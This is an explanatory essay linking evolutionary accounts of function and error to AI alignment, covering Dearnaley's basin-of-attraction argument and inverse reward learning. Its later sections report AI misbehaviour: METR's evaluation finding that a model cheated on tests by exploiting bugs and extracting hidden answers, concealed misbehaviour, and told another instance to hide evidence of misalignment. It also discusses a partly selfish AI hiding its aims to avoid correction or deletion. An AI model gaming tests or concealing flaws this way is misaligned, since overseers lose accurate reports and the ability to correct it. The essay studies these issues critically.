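Artificial sweeteners, one of the remedies that Bostrom and Sandberg mention, resemble the pill in that both let people have a pleasure without the effect that made it evolve. If sweeteners work as intended, they raise fitness by preventing disease, whereas the pill lowers it by preventing pregnancy. People use both for their own reasons, not for their effect on fitness. The case against the sweet tooth does not justify suppressing appetite in general. Bostrom and Sandberg cite evidence that mildly overweight people have lower mortality than people who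 are underweight or obese, and suggest that an aversion to unhealthy food might be safer.

### Why most alarms are false

Some mechanisms constantly produce errors even when their environment hasn't changed. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains this with what he calls the smoke-detector principle. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast, because a less sensitive alarm might fail to detect a fire.

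His rule, which he contributed to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), concerns defences that an animal cannot perform by halves, such as vomiting or panic. The defence is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. For a single danger that strikes with probability p, this means

cost of defence < p × (harm without the defence − harm with it).

Suppose an animal uses 200 units of energy to run away and loses 20,000 if it is attacked, and running always prevents the attack. Fleeing then saves energy on average if the chance of an attack is above 1% (200 / 20,000). If running only halved the loss, the threshold would be 2%.

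An animal that hears a hundred rustles, each with a 2% chance of being a predator, will lose 20,000 units if it runs every time, and about 98 of those flights will be unnecessary. If it stays put every time, it will suffer about two attacks and lose 40,000 units. The animal that always runs does better, though an observer who watched it bolt from the wind all day might think its nerves were faulty.

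Batista (2022), in *The Smoke Detector Principle*, reproduces a version with a lion, in which panic uses 100 calories and being eaten counts as a loss of 100,000. Panic is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above one in a thousand. The passage's conclusion that 999 flights out of 1,000 will be unnecessary is right only for noises exactly at that threshold. Louder noises more often come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower, though it can still be very high. Nesse writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

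A large number of false alarms is therefore evidence of neither malfunction nor health. If a man panics in the supermarket every Saturday, where his risk of attack is perhaps one in ten million, his alarm goes off at a far lower risk than the relative harms of false alarms and missed attacks would justify. To find out whether the alarm is broken, one would have to know what sets it off and whether that would have been a useful cue in the conditions under which the alarm evolved.

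Nesse's rule compares harms to fitness, which a person may weigh differently. If someone finds an hour of terror ten times as bad as its effect on fitness would suggest, the harm from the defence is 2,000 instead of 200, and by her own standard the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. When the risk is between those two figures, her alarm does what selection favoured, but she would be better off without it. Nesse thinks drugs that block unnecessary defences relieve a great deal of suffering. He adds that blocking defences brings a net benefit only if one can tell when they will be needed, because the same drug would also block a defence that was needed.

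### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

Doctors have to decide which of these conditions to call disorders. In the early 1990s, Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of psychiatric diagnosis, proposed that a disorder is a *harmful dysfunction*, so a condition must involve both harm and dysfunction to count. *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (Lilienfeld and Marino, 1995) describes dysfunction in his account as a system's failure to do what natural selection designed it to do, and harm as a value judgement that the condition is undesirable.

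On this account, the infertile woman has a disorder because her tubes cannot perform their function and she is worse off for it. A contented man with a vasectomy has a dysfunction but no disorder, because it does not harm him. The jealous man does great harm, but if jealousy evolved to drive off rivals, he has no dysfunction and so no disorder. He may still need treatment, and his wife may need police protection. The cola drinker's diabetes is a disorder, but his craving is not.

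Lilienfeld and Marino reject defining disorder by two necessary conditions. They take their alternative from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people often sort things by resemblance to typical examples. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and people can use the word "bird" without knowing a rule that covers both. If "disorder" works this way, schizophrenia is a clear case, other conditions resemble it to varying degrees, and disorder has no exact boundary.

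Dyslexia shows why this view is attractive. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so no part of the brain can have evolved for reading, and reading badly is not itself the failure of an evolved function. Wakefield could answer that some older mechanism for processing speech sounds has failed. Bostrom and Sandberg report that dyslexia may arise from minor variations in such processing, but also that it is linked to unusual visual and spatial abilities that might have been useful to foragers. If a variation did no harm before anyone could read, it is hard to call it a dysfunction, even though dyslexia can be a serious handicap today.

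Christopher Boorse, whose statistical theory of malfunction does not rely on evolutionary history, criticises the other half of Wakefield's definition, the requirement of harm. Wakefield offers ten conditions that he considers harmless dysfunctions and not medical disorders. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's harm-based critique*, replies that Wakefield can exclude them only with distinctions that medicine does not recognise. It seems odd that a small tumour should become a disease on the day it starts to hurt. Wakefield can say that the tumour was already a threat, but a benign growth that never causes trouble would still be a problem for him, since a pathologist would call it abnormal. Part of this dispute is about the word "pathological". If it means only that a part is working below the normal range, the man with the vasectomy can accept the label, because it gives nobody a reason to operate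 on him.

### Homosexuality in 1973

In other cases the label has mattered a great deal. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Protesters disrupted its meetings and won panels where they could argue that homosexuality was a normal variation. At one of these, in 1972, a psychiatrist in a mask and cloak told his colleagues that he was gay and that more than two hundred other gay psychiatrists met secretly at the annual meetings. Hectors (2023) writes in *Homosexuality in the DSM* that the protests led Robert Spitzer, a member of the APA's committee on diagnoses, to ask whether homosexuality was a disorder or merely "suboptimal". Spitzer proposed that a mental disorder should involve distress or a general impairment of social functioning. Many gay people had neither, and in December 1973 the APA's trustees voted to remove homosexuality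 from the list.

Wakefield thinks the 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder can be explained only with a harm clause, which counts a dysfunction as a disorder only if it is harmful. Boorse denies this. Facts about reproduction could not have settled the matter. People attracted only to their own sex probably have fewer children on average, but low fitness is not a dysfunction, and nuns have fewer children too. To show a dysfunction, someone would have had to identify a mechanism that selection had favoured because it produced attraction to the other sex, and show that it could not do this in gay people. Nobody had done so in 1973. With a harm clause, psychiatrists did not have to wait for the answer, because a gay man whose life went well by his own standard would not have had a disorder even if they had found such a dysfunction.

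It is hard to say which harms count. In 1960 an American could lose his job or go to prison for being gay. If those harms counted, a legislature could create or cure a disorder by changing the law. A defender of the harm clause should therefore exclude the harm that other people do in response to a condition. This would also exclude much of the unhappiness that people once cited to defend classifying homosexuality as a disorder, because it came from how others treated gay people.

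Spitzer's use of distress ran into the same problem. The APA replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people troubled by their own homosexuality. Richard Green, a psychiatrist who had argued for removing the old diagnosis, thought the new category preserved the same prejudice in disguise, and resigned from the committee. A young man may be miserable about being gay because his family has taught him that it is shameful. He fails by his current standard. But if he would give up that standard after leaving home and thinking it over, his attraction to men was never the failure, and a treatment that removed it would have treated the wrong thing.

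### Whether cognitive biases are errors

Psychologists have catalogued dozens of biases, most of them by comparing people's answers with the rules of logic or probability. In one well-known problem, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. People are asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease.

Among 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive. About 5% of the other 999, or 50 people, also test positive. So the chance that someone who tests positive is ill is 1 in 51, or about 2%. When researchers asked staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School this question in the 1970s, 18% said 2% and 45% said 95%. Those who said 95% seemed to be ignoring the base rate, meaning how rare the disease is.

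Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, suspected that the format of the question caused the errors. Ancestral humans encountered events, such as five successful hunts out of the last twenty in the north canyon, rather than written percentages. Counts like these are easy to update, because one more failure makes it five out of twenty-one, and they preserve the sample size, which "25%" loses. If selection produced a mechanism for reasoning about such events, it should take counts as its input. Giving it percentages would be like typing binary numbers into a calculator built for decimals. The calculator would treat "10" as ten instead of two and give the wrong result without being broken.

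They gave different versions of the problem to groups of 25 Stanford students:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 12% |
| Percentages, with the unclear terms explained | 36% |
| Counts, with the percentages repeated in brackets | 56%, and 64% in a second group |
| Counts only | 72%, and 80% in a second group |
| Counts, with students marking 100 squares to represent people | 92% |

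The last version used a disease that affects 1 person in 100, because 1,000 squares would not fit on the page. Stricter marking, which counts as wrong two students who forgot that the sick person also tests positive, lowers the 92% to 84%. Clearer wording explains some of the improvement but not most of it. Of the nine students who solved the clarified percentage version, seven wrote out their working, and all seven turned the problem into a count of people.

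The original question was also unclear, so some of these biased answers may have been good answers to a different question. A doctor normally tests people who already have symptoms, for whom a 1 in 1,000 chance of illness is much too low. If the doctor starts from an even chance that the patient is ill, the correct answer is about 95%. A student who takes "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false will also answer 95%, which is correct on that reading.

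Later work has been less encouraging. A meta-analysis of 35 studies found that people solve such problems about 4% of the time with probabilities and 24% of the time with natural frequencies, the counts that come from following one population through the problem. That is a large improvement, but three quarters of people still fail. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that many of them fail after translating the counts back into probabilities, which they know from school. This partly defends Cosmides and Tooby, since the failures of people who abandon the counts don't test a mechanism that needs counts. But if evolution equipped people to reason with frequencies, it is surprising that a few years of school so readily lead them to use probabilities instead.

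Barbey and Sloman argue instead, in *Base-rate respect*, that counts help because they make it obvious that the sick people who test positive are a subset of everyone who tests positive. On their account, any other format that showed this would also help, so no special mechanism for frequencies is necessary. Several results in a review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, support this view. When advanced medical students worked from diagrams that displayed all the relevant groups, 73% succeeded with probabilities and 80% with counts. In another study, students trained with diagrams improved about equally whether the wording used chances or frequencies. Keren, van Rooij and Schul (2007) think that set relations cannot be the whole explanation either, because people often fail even when a problem makes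 those relations explicit.

The evidence for an evolved frequency mechanism is therefore weak, but the evidence that format matters is strong. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from probabilities the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer, but 87% could after they learned to translate the figures into natural frequencies.

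The wrong answers can still be errors even if Cosmides and Tooby are right. Suppose a doctor's mind works properly but has been given the wrong kind of number, and she tells a healthy woman that she almost certainly has a disease. The doctor wanted to inform her patient and misinformed her instead, so she failed by her own standard, whether or not anything in her mind malfunctioned. Stanovich similarly complains, according to the psychologist Susan Blackmore's review of his book, that evolutionary psychologists often treat apparent errors of reasoning as adaptations, which were designed to serve the genes. Even where they are right about the history, the errors may not serve the person who makes them.

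Other biases might be useful because they are biased. Johnson (2013) describes a principle called error management, which says that when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other and the true odds are uncertain, it can be better to lean towards the less harmful mistake. This extends the smoke-detector principle to decisions in general. It supports acting in a biased way, but not necessarily holding a biased belief. Cosmides and Tooby point out that estimating a probability and deciding what to do are different tasks, so an animal could correctly estimate a 2% risk of a predator and still run.

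Selection may sometimes have worked more crudely, by making people feel that danger is likely when it is not. A man with such a bias boards a plane convinced that it will probably crash. If his fear only made him check his seat belt, it would do him very little harm. But he will also rely on the belief in other decisions, such as whether to take a job in Sydney, and there it will mislead him.

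## Whether made things inherit their makers' purposes

The man who expects his plane to crash fails by his own standard, but people judge machines by what their makers built them to do. A lift that stops between floors is faulty because its engineers built it to take people to a floor. An AI that ignores its makers' goals looks faulty in the same way. But nothing is wrong with the childless couple, who ignore what selection favoured when it shaped them. This raises the question of why the AI should be judged differently.

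*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (Dearnaley, 2024) answers that evolved beings get their purposes from selection, whereas made things inherit theirs from whoever made them. A longer post from the same year, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (Dearnaley, 2024), sets out the argument in 23 steps, phrased from an AI's point of view for the convenience of future AI readers. Its core is:

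1. Every agent either evolved or has a maker.
2. An evolved being's purpose is whatever would maximise its fitness, at least compared with slightly different versions of itself.
3. A made thing has no fitness of its own, so its purpose is what its maker intended, or would have intended but for mistakes.
4. Humans make AIs.
5. So an AI's purpose is to do what its makers would have wanted it to do if they had been more capable.
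6. An AI that pursues something else has a design flaw or a malfunction.
7. An AI that is already close to aligned will understand this and want the flaw corrected.

If one AI builds another, Dearnaley follows the chain back to the humans who started it. His examples for step 3 include spiders' webs, which are for catching insects and ought to be mended if they have holes. Plate tectonics raises mountains but has no purpose, because it neither evolved nor had a maker.

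For a trained AI, "design flaw" is usually the better term in step 6. A lift with a snapped cable has departed from its design, but a lift with too weak a motor may match its design exactly. Engineers design an AI's training but not each resulting goal, so training can go exactly as they specified and still produce goals that nobody wanted.

### Fitness or what people want

A made thing can inherit only a purpose its maker has, so if the purpose of a human being is fitness, as in step 2, an AI should inherit the purpose of promoting human fitness. Dearnaley sometimes accepts this. He defines the purpose of a made object as its tendency to produce outcomes that maximise its creator's fitness, and in a comment he describes an AI whose goal is "fundamentally to maximize its creators' reproductive fitness".

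Condoms are made to prevent pregnancy, but if their purpose were human evolutionary fitness, a condom that split would often do its job better than one that held. By the same standard, an AI that managed a couple's shopping should let the woman run out of contraceptive pills. A commenter on the second post objects that hardly anyone wants an AI like this, and asks where the argument rules it out. The commenter adds that selection would favour a tool that raised its makers' fitness in ways they never intended, so Dearnaley cannot dismiss such effects as errors.

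If the inherited purpose is instead whatever the makers want, the condom should hold and the AI should reorder the pills. But fitness is then no longer part of the AI's purpose, though considering it may still help the AI predict what people want.

Dearnaley has moved towards this second answer. In 2024 he thought it unclear whether people who crave sugar would want an AI to serve the cravings they have or the cravings that would suit them better. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025), he expects AIs to ask people about such cases and proposes an answer based on idealised preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. *Constitutional AI Alignment* (Dearnaley, 2026), a set of draft principles for training an AI, gives the AI the goal of fulfilling people's aims rather than maximising their fitness, because maximising fitness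 might mean turning people into bacteria so that the same resources could support far more of them.

A commenter tests the draft by imagining an AI that makes everyone sterile and immortal, then mass-produces engineered children who have no clear relatives and are easy to satisfy. Here Dearnaley returns to evolutionary fitness, and replies that it rules this out because every living person would be left with no fitness. But the couple will leave no descendants either, and nobody has wronged them, because unlike the AI's victims they chose this.

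The commenter then suggests that the AI could insert each person's best alleles into children that person had not parented. People might keep their genetic fitness, in some sense, and still hate the plan. Dearnaley's other objection, that people would be extremely unhappy, applies to both versions and does not involve fitness.

### Makers, parents and natural selection

Step 3 has a simpler defence that does not involve fitness. Makers have intentions and interests, and selection has neither. An AI that ignores its makers falls short of a standard they set and may harm them, whereas the couple only score low on a measure.

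A maker can set a terrible standard. A commenter on Dearnaley's first post gives the example of a suicidal death cultist who builds an AI to kill everyone. If that AI refused, it would be defective by its maker's intention, but everyone else would have good reason not to repair it. Dearnaley replies that such people are unlikely to be the first to build a very powerful AI. This addresses how likely the danger is, but it gives no reason to defer to the maker's intention.

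Parents also have intentions and interests. Suppose two farmers have a son because they want someone to take over the farm. They spend eighteen years teaching him about cattle, but he becomes a nurse. They are disappointed and may have to sell the land, but he is not malfunctioning. He would not be malfunctioning even if they had picked him from several embryos for his strength. So what people deliberately bring into existence does not always inherit their purpose for it.

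Dearnaley would answer that the son evolved. The AI in his draft principles says that it will not re-enact a teenager's rebellion against parents, because it is neither evolved nor human. But he also discusses uploads, copies of human minds running on computers. Engineers would have made the upload and might be able to edit its motives to suit their own. Dearnaley says that doing so would be brainwashing a person into slavery, because the upload's motives are evolved human ones. So even on his view, a thing whose makers have plans for it need not exist for their sake. Having interests of their own seems to protect both the upload and the farmers' son.

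He denies that an AI has any such interests because it has no genes and so no fitness to promote. But the couple's interests do not depend on their fitness. If a storm sinks their boat, they lose something they love, and the loss would be no worse if it also cost them a descendant they did not want. If fitness is not what makes the loss bad for them, we cannot conclude from an AI's lack of fitness that nothing is bad for it. Whether an AI has interests must depend on something else, such as whether it can suffer, and philosophers disagree about that.

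Dearnaley's better argument is that designers can choose what an AI wants. They could try to build one that cares only about people and so would give up nothing by serving them. He points out that natural selection could not produce such a creature, because a species that served an unrelated species and never itself would not be evolutionarily stable. He compares this AI to the talking cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which wants to be eaten, and admits that the comparison makes people uneasy. His argument may be a good reason to build AIs that way, but it does not show that an AI that already wants something else is mistaken about its purpose.

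People can correct a dangerous machine without showing that it inherits its makers' purposes. Farmers can likewise pen in a bull that charges at visitors without claiming that it has misunderstood what it is for.

### Why an AI would care

A commenter on the longer post thinks Dearnaley uses "purpose" for two things, the reason something exists and the aim it has. The commenter asks why an AI that noticed a difference between the two would change its aim. It might conclude that its makers had given it a goal that defeated their own purpose, and think "too bad for them!" Similarly, the couple can know why their desires evolved and still use contraception.

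Dearnaley argues for a change of aim by comparing three goal systems. U is what the AI now uses to choose between outcomes, and U′ is a proposed revision. U* is the ideal, under which the AI would make the choices its makers would want if they were more capable. Nobody can compute U*, and it may not be fully defined.

A domestic assistant whose only goal, U, is a low grocery bill spends £60 a week, mostly on lentils. Under U′, which also values a varied diet at £25 a week, it would spend £75. Judged by U, switching to U′ makes things worse by £15. Judged by U′, the lentils score −60 and the varied diet scores −75 + 25, or −50, so switching makes things better by £10. Each goal scores better by its own standard, and neither result shows what the household wants.

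Dearnaley concludes that the AI should ignore both verdicts and use evidence to estimate whether U or U′ is closer to U*. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking that U and U′ are equally likely to be closer. The household then throws away the lentils and orders a takeaway, which is four times as likely if U′ is closer. The assistant should raise its probability that U′ is closer from 50% to 80%.

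That is good reasoning, and an assistant with almost any goal could follow it. But an assistant that cares only about the bill has learned that the household would probably prefer a different assistant, which by its own standard is a reason to hide what it is doing. To act on its estimate, it would have to care about U*, and then the bill would not be its only goal. Dearnaley says that every consistent goal system prefers itself to any alternative, but a system that aims to satisfy the household could recommend its own revision. He recognises something close to this when he says that an AI built for value learning does not need his argument, because it is already designed to find out what people value.

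He also points out that people sometimes change their values in ways that go against their existing values. But they usually do so because of another value they hold, as the jealous man does out of love for his wife.

### The basin of attraction

A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Dearnaley argues that full alignment has a basin like this, so engineers would only have to get an AI's goals close enough to right at the first attempt for the AI to help with the rest.

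He requires that the AI be willing to revise U, that it guide the revisions by what people want, and that the revisions make progress overall without taking the AI out of the basin. The process does not require a single ideal. If there were two slightly different versions of U*, an AI far from both could approach both at once and would have to choose between them only when it got close.

Dearnaley's first post sets out what the AI has to know in four propositions totalling 231 words: that fallible humans engineered its goals, that those humans would want its goals to match their own, that this match is the correct design specification, and that the AI should do what they want when its wishes conflict with theirs. He thought that missing this target would take a blunder on the scale of leaving the wings off an aeroplane. He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, several questions about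 how an AI should behave, and its answers suggested to him that it was already in the basin. His second post says more cautiously that GPT-4 might not be quite inside.

A commenter on the first post replied that "knowing what we want is different than wanting what we want". The 231 words measure how much an AI must know, but an AI could explain all four propositions perfectly and act on none of them. Dearnaley largely accepts this. He lists caring about what people want among the things an AI must have from the start. He also agreed with the commenter who had distinguished two meanings of "purpose" that the hard part is getting an AI to act consistently as if its purpose were to do what people want. So the basin, if there is one, includes only AIs that already care about what people want. Such an AI could use information about inherited purpose to work out which of its remaining traits to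 change, but that information could not make an AI care in the first place.

Many AIs might care a little about people and a little about themselves. Dearnaley imagines a scale with complete devotion to the makers at one end and the self-interest of an evolved being at the other. Somewhere between them is a balance point beyond which the AI no longer accepts correction and replies that it is happy to be a mistake. He expects an AI with only slight self-interest to accept correction, because it would need a good deal of self-interest to persist in what was clearly a design flaw.

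Another commenter expects a partly selfish AI to hide its selfishness, for fear that people would delete it. Dearnaley asks why it would try to become more selfish, since it has no ideal of selfishness to aim at. But the AI would not need to become more selfish to avoid correction. It would only have to keep the selfishness it has and hide it.

Dearnaley also predicts that competent designers will not build a powerful agent whose goals oppose their own. He admits that this begs the question about the first such AI, because people will build it before they have mastered the technique.

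Some later writers are more hopeful about the gap between knowing and wanting. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that a system that learns language at scale also learns what it is to make a promise, answer an accusation or offer an excuse, and that large models seem to acquire strong tendencies to follow human norms as they do so. If so, the gap may be smaller for a language model than for the assistant that cares only about the bill. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* reports that davidad, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, thinks some AI systems are already far enough "in basin" that their further reflection will probably go well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but considers the larger problem hard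 and unsolved.

Good behaviour is some evidence that a model cares about people. It is weaker evidence that the model would accept changes to its goals, because a nurse may be kind to every patient and still resist anyone who tries to change her values.

### What training reinforces

Makers also shape an AI by rewarding some of its behaviour, and can reward behaviour they did not intend. Suppose engineers train a model to write software and reward it when its programs pass automatic tests. Its honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Occasionally it finds the expected answers in a file and copies them, which works 90% of the time. Assume for simplicity that each method's share of attempts grows in proportion to how often it passes. The ratio of copying to honest work then triples each round. If copying starts at 1% of attempts, it makes up about 71% after five rounds. The calculation is the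 same as for natural selection, but with a much larger advantage.

Garson's theory lets trial-and-error learning create functions. Training reinforced copying because it passed the tests, so on this theory the function of copying is to pass the tests, and it does that very well. But the engineers wanted working software, which copying does not produce. Millikan's derived functions may support the engineers. If the training process has the function of producing a model that writes working software, the model can derive the function of writing working software from that process, even if one of its habits survived for another reason. The engineers should fix the tests on either theory.

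This model is more like the man who donates sperm as often as the clinics allow than like the couple, because it achieves exactly the effect that training favoured. The couple use contraception to enjoy sex without the effect for which selection favoured it. A model more like them would be one that learned to write tidy code because tidy code usually passed, then kept tidying in a new setting where this broke the program. The difference matters because better tests would help to prevent the copying, but a model could learn to tidy from perfectly good tests.

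METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had to choose between these standards in June 2026, when it set out to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced Sol the following month as the company's new flagship model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. It does not measure how long the AI can keep running.

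Sol often cheated, which METR defines as improving its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of setup. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

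| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to readings from a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone in bare feet and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

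METR usually counts cheating as failure, which judges Sol by what the task writers meant. A company that needs working software should care about that standard. Someone who wants to know how well Sol can beat a test should instead count cheating as success, which judges Sol by what the scorer would accept. Even for the company, 11.3 hours may be too low, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Discarding those attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

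The evaluation did not record what Sol's training had rewarded. If training rewarded similar exploits, then on Garson's theory Sol's cheating has the function of raising its score. But the cheating could have other causes, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Sol's behaviour also bears on whether an AI would welcome correction. METR noted that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to tell another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. An AI that wanted people to find and fix its flaws would have shown them the evidence. These incidents do not show how Sol usually behaves, but they are the opposite of what Dearnaley expects from an AI inside the basin.

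METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Dearnaley likewise warns that if an AI might be deceptive, asking whether it accepts correction is not enough. He suggests trying to reduce its self-interest while it is still securely confined, and seeing whether it lets you.

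## Telling preferences from mistakes in human behaviour

An AI designed only to do what people want has to learn what they want, mainly from what they do, and some of what they do is a mistake. A value learner therefore needs a *theory of error*, an account of which human choices are mistakes and which express what the person values. There are strong reasons to think it cannot learn this theory just by observing people, however long it observes them.

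### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, engineers give a program a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible action in each situation, and the program looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a driver always takes the coast road although the motorway is ten minutes faster, the program might infer that she likes the view.

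To do this, the program needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. It could assume that people always choose the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the truth. If a man who prefers tea once picked up a colleague's coffee, the program would have to conclude that he doesn't always prefer tea. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

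P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)).

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, R(a) is its reward, and β (beta) is how reliably the person chooses what is better. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is large, they almost always choose the best option. With two options, the formula implies that the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals β times the difference between their rewards.

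This noisy-choice model handles random slips well, because they average out over many choices. A mistake that someone keeps making does not average out, so the model treats it as a preference.

### Cake or salad

Suppose a woman eats lunch in a canteen that offers cake or salad, and she takes cake on 80 days out of 100. The odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. What this says about her values depends on what the learner assumes about her mistakes:

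| Assumption | Inferred reward | Predicted share of cake |
|---|---|---|
| She tends to choose what is better (β = 1) | Cake is better by 1.39 | 80% |
| She tends to choose what is worse (β = −1) | Salad is better by 1.39 | 80% |
| β = 1, but temptation adds 2.0 to the pull of cake | Salad is better by 0.61 | 80% |

Temptation here means something that makes her more likely to take cake without making cake any better for her. It adds 2.0 to the log-odds of her taking cake. Since the total is 1.39, the learner must infer that the real difference in reward is −0.61.

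All three explanations fit her lunches equally well. As with the childless couple's prescriptions, more of the same evidence would not show which is right. An assistant ordering lunch for her would choose cake if it assumed the first explanation and salad if it assumed either of the others.

Choices made in advance can help. Suppose cake tempts her only when she can see it, and the canteen lets her order on Monday for Friday. If temptation explains her choices, she should order salad about 65% of the time on Mondays. If she simply prefers cake, she should still choose it 80% of the time. Ordering salad 65% of the time would show that she doesn't have a simple, constant preference for cake. But perhaps she misjudges on Monday how much she will enjoy cake on Friday, and judges correctly at the counter. To decide between this explanation and temptation, the learner has to assume something about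 when she is the better judge, which it can't infer from her choices on the two days.

A learner can also be wrong about which options someone had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who has no real way to judge a cheaper product on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the learner's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. This could happen in the canteen if it ran out of salad on 75 of the 100 days. If the woman took salad on 20 of the other 25 days, she ate cake on 80 days in total but chose salad over cake by 4 to 1 when both were available. With β = 1, salad is then better by 1.39, but a learner that didn't account for the shortage would infer that cake is better by 1.39. This error is easier to correct than a wrong assumption about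 temptation, because canteen staff can say when the salad ran out.

### The easy goal inference problem

Even complete data about a person's behaviour might not reveal what the person wants. In 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem", so called because it removes every practical obstacle. The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

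For the woman in the canteen, the table would include her Monday orders, her answers to every possible question about cake, and what she would say about cake after thinking about it for ten years. It would not mark any of these entries as mistakes.

Predictive accuracy, which machine-learning researchers usually use to choose between models, is not enough to improve on human decisions. A perfectly accurate model of a doctor only lets a machine do what she would have done, including her misdiagnoses. To do better, the machine needs to know which of her decisions were mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair". He thinks a simple model of error is good enough for a narrow task such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

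Christiano says that if there were a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, but that this is not the answer he is looking for. If decisions were judged by that standard, the couple's prescriptions would be errors.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this worry. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Her *policy*, π, is what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward fit her behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume the learner knows the whole policy in advance.

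Any reward function can fit any behaviour π, because we can pair it with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. The woman in the canteen might want above all to collect stamps, but have a planner so defective that it makes her eat cake instead.

A learner that knows nothing about the reward also has no safe policy to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result about *regret*, the difference between what a policy achieves and the best that was possible. Whatever the learner does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

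The obvious reply is that the stamp-collecting explanation is absurdly contrived, and that scientists avoid such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then describe three *degenerate* explanations, which fit perfectly but reveal nothing useful about what a person wants:

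- The planner ignores the reward and always outputs π, and the reward is zero for everything. The woman wants nothing.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She does the worst thing available every time.

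The proof that these are about as simple as any explanation can be runs as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces π, and this takes only a short instruction. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. Each degenerate explanation consists of a program for π and a few extra lines.
3. So each degenerate explanation is nearly as short as the shortest one that fits.

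Suppose the shortest program for π has 1,000,000 bits, the instruction in step 1 takes 50 bits, and the extra lines in step 2 take 100. Then any explanation that fits needs at least 999,950 bits, and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100.

The same approach produces an opposite for every explanation. If we reverse all the rewards and make the planner seek whatever it used to avoid, the behaviour stays the same. The reversal takes very little extra code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what the woman wants from its opposite. This is the same problem that β = −1 posed in the canteen.

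Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than degenerate ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, and people disagree about that between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements. Finally, many people have looked for a simple rule that separates preferences from errors, and nobody has found one.

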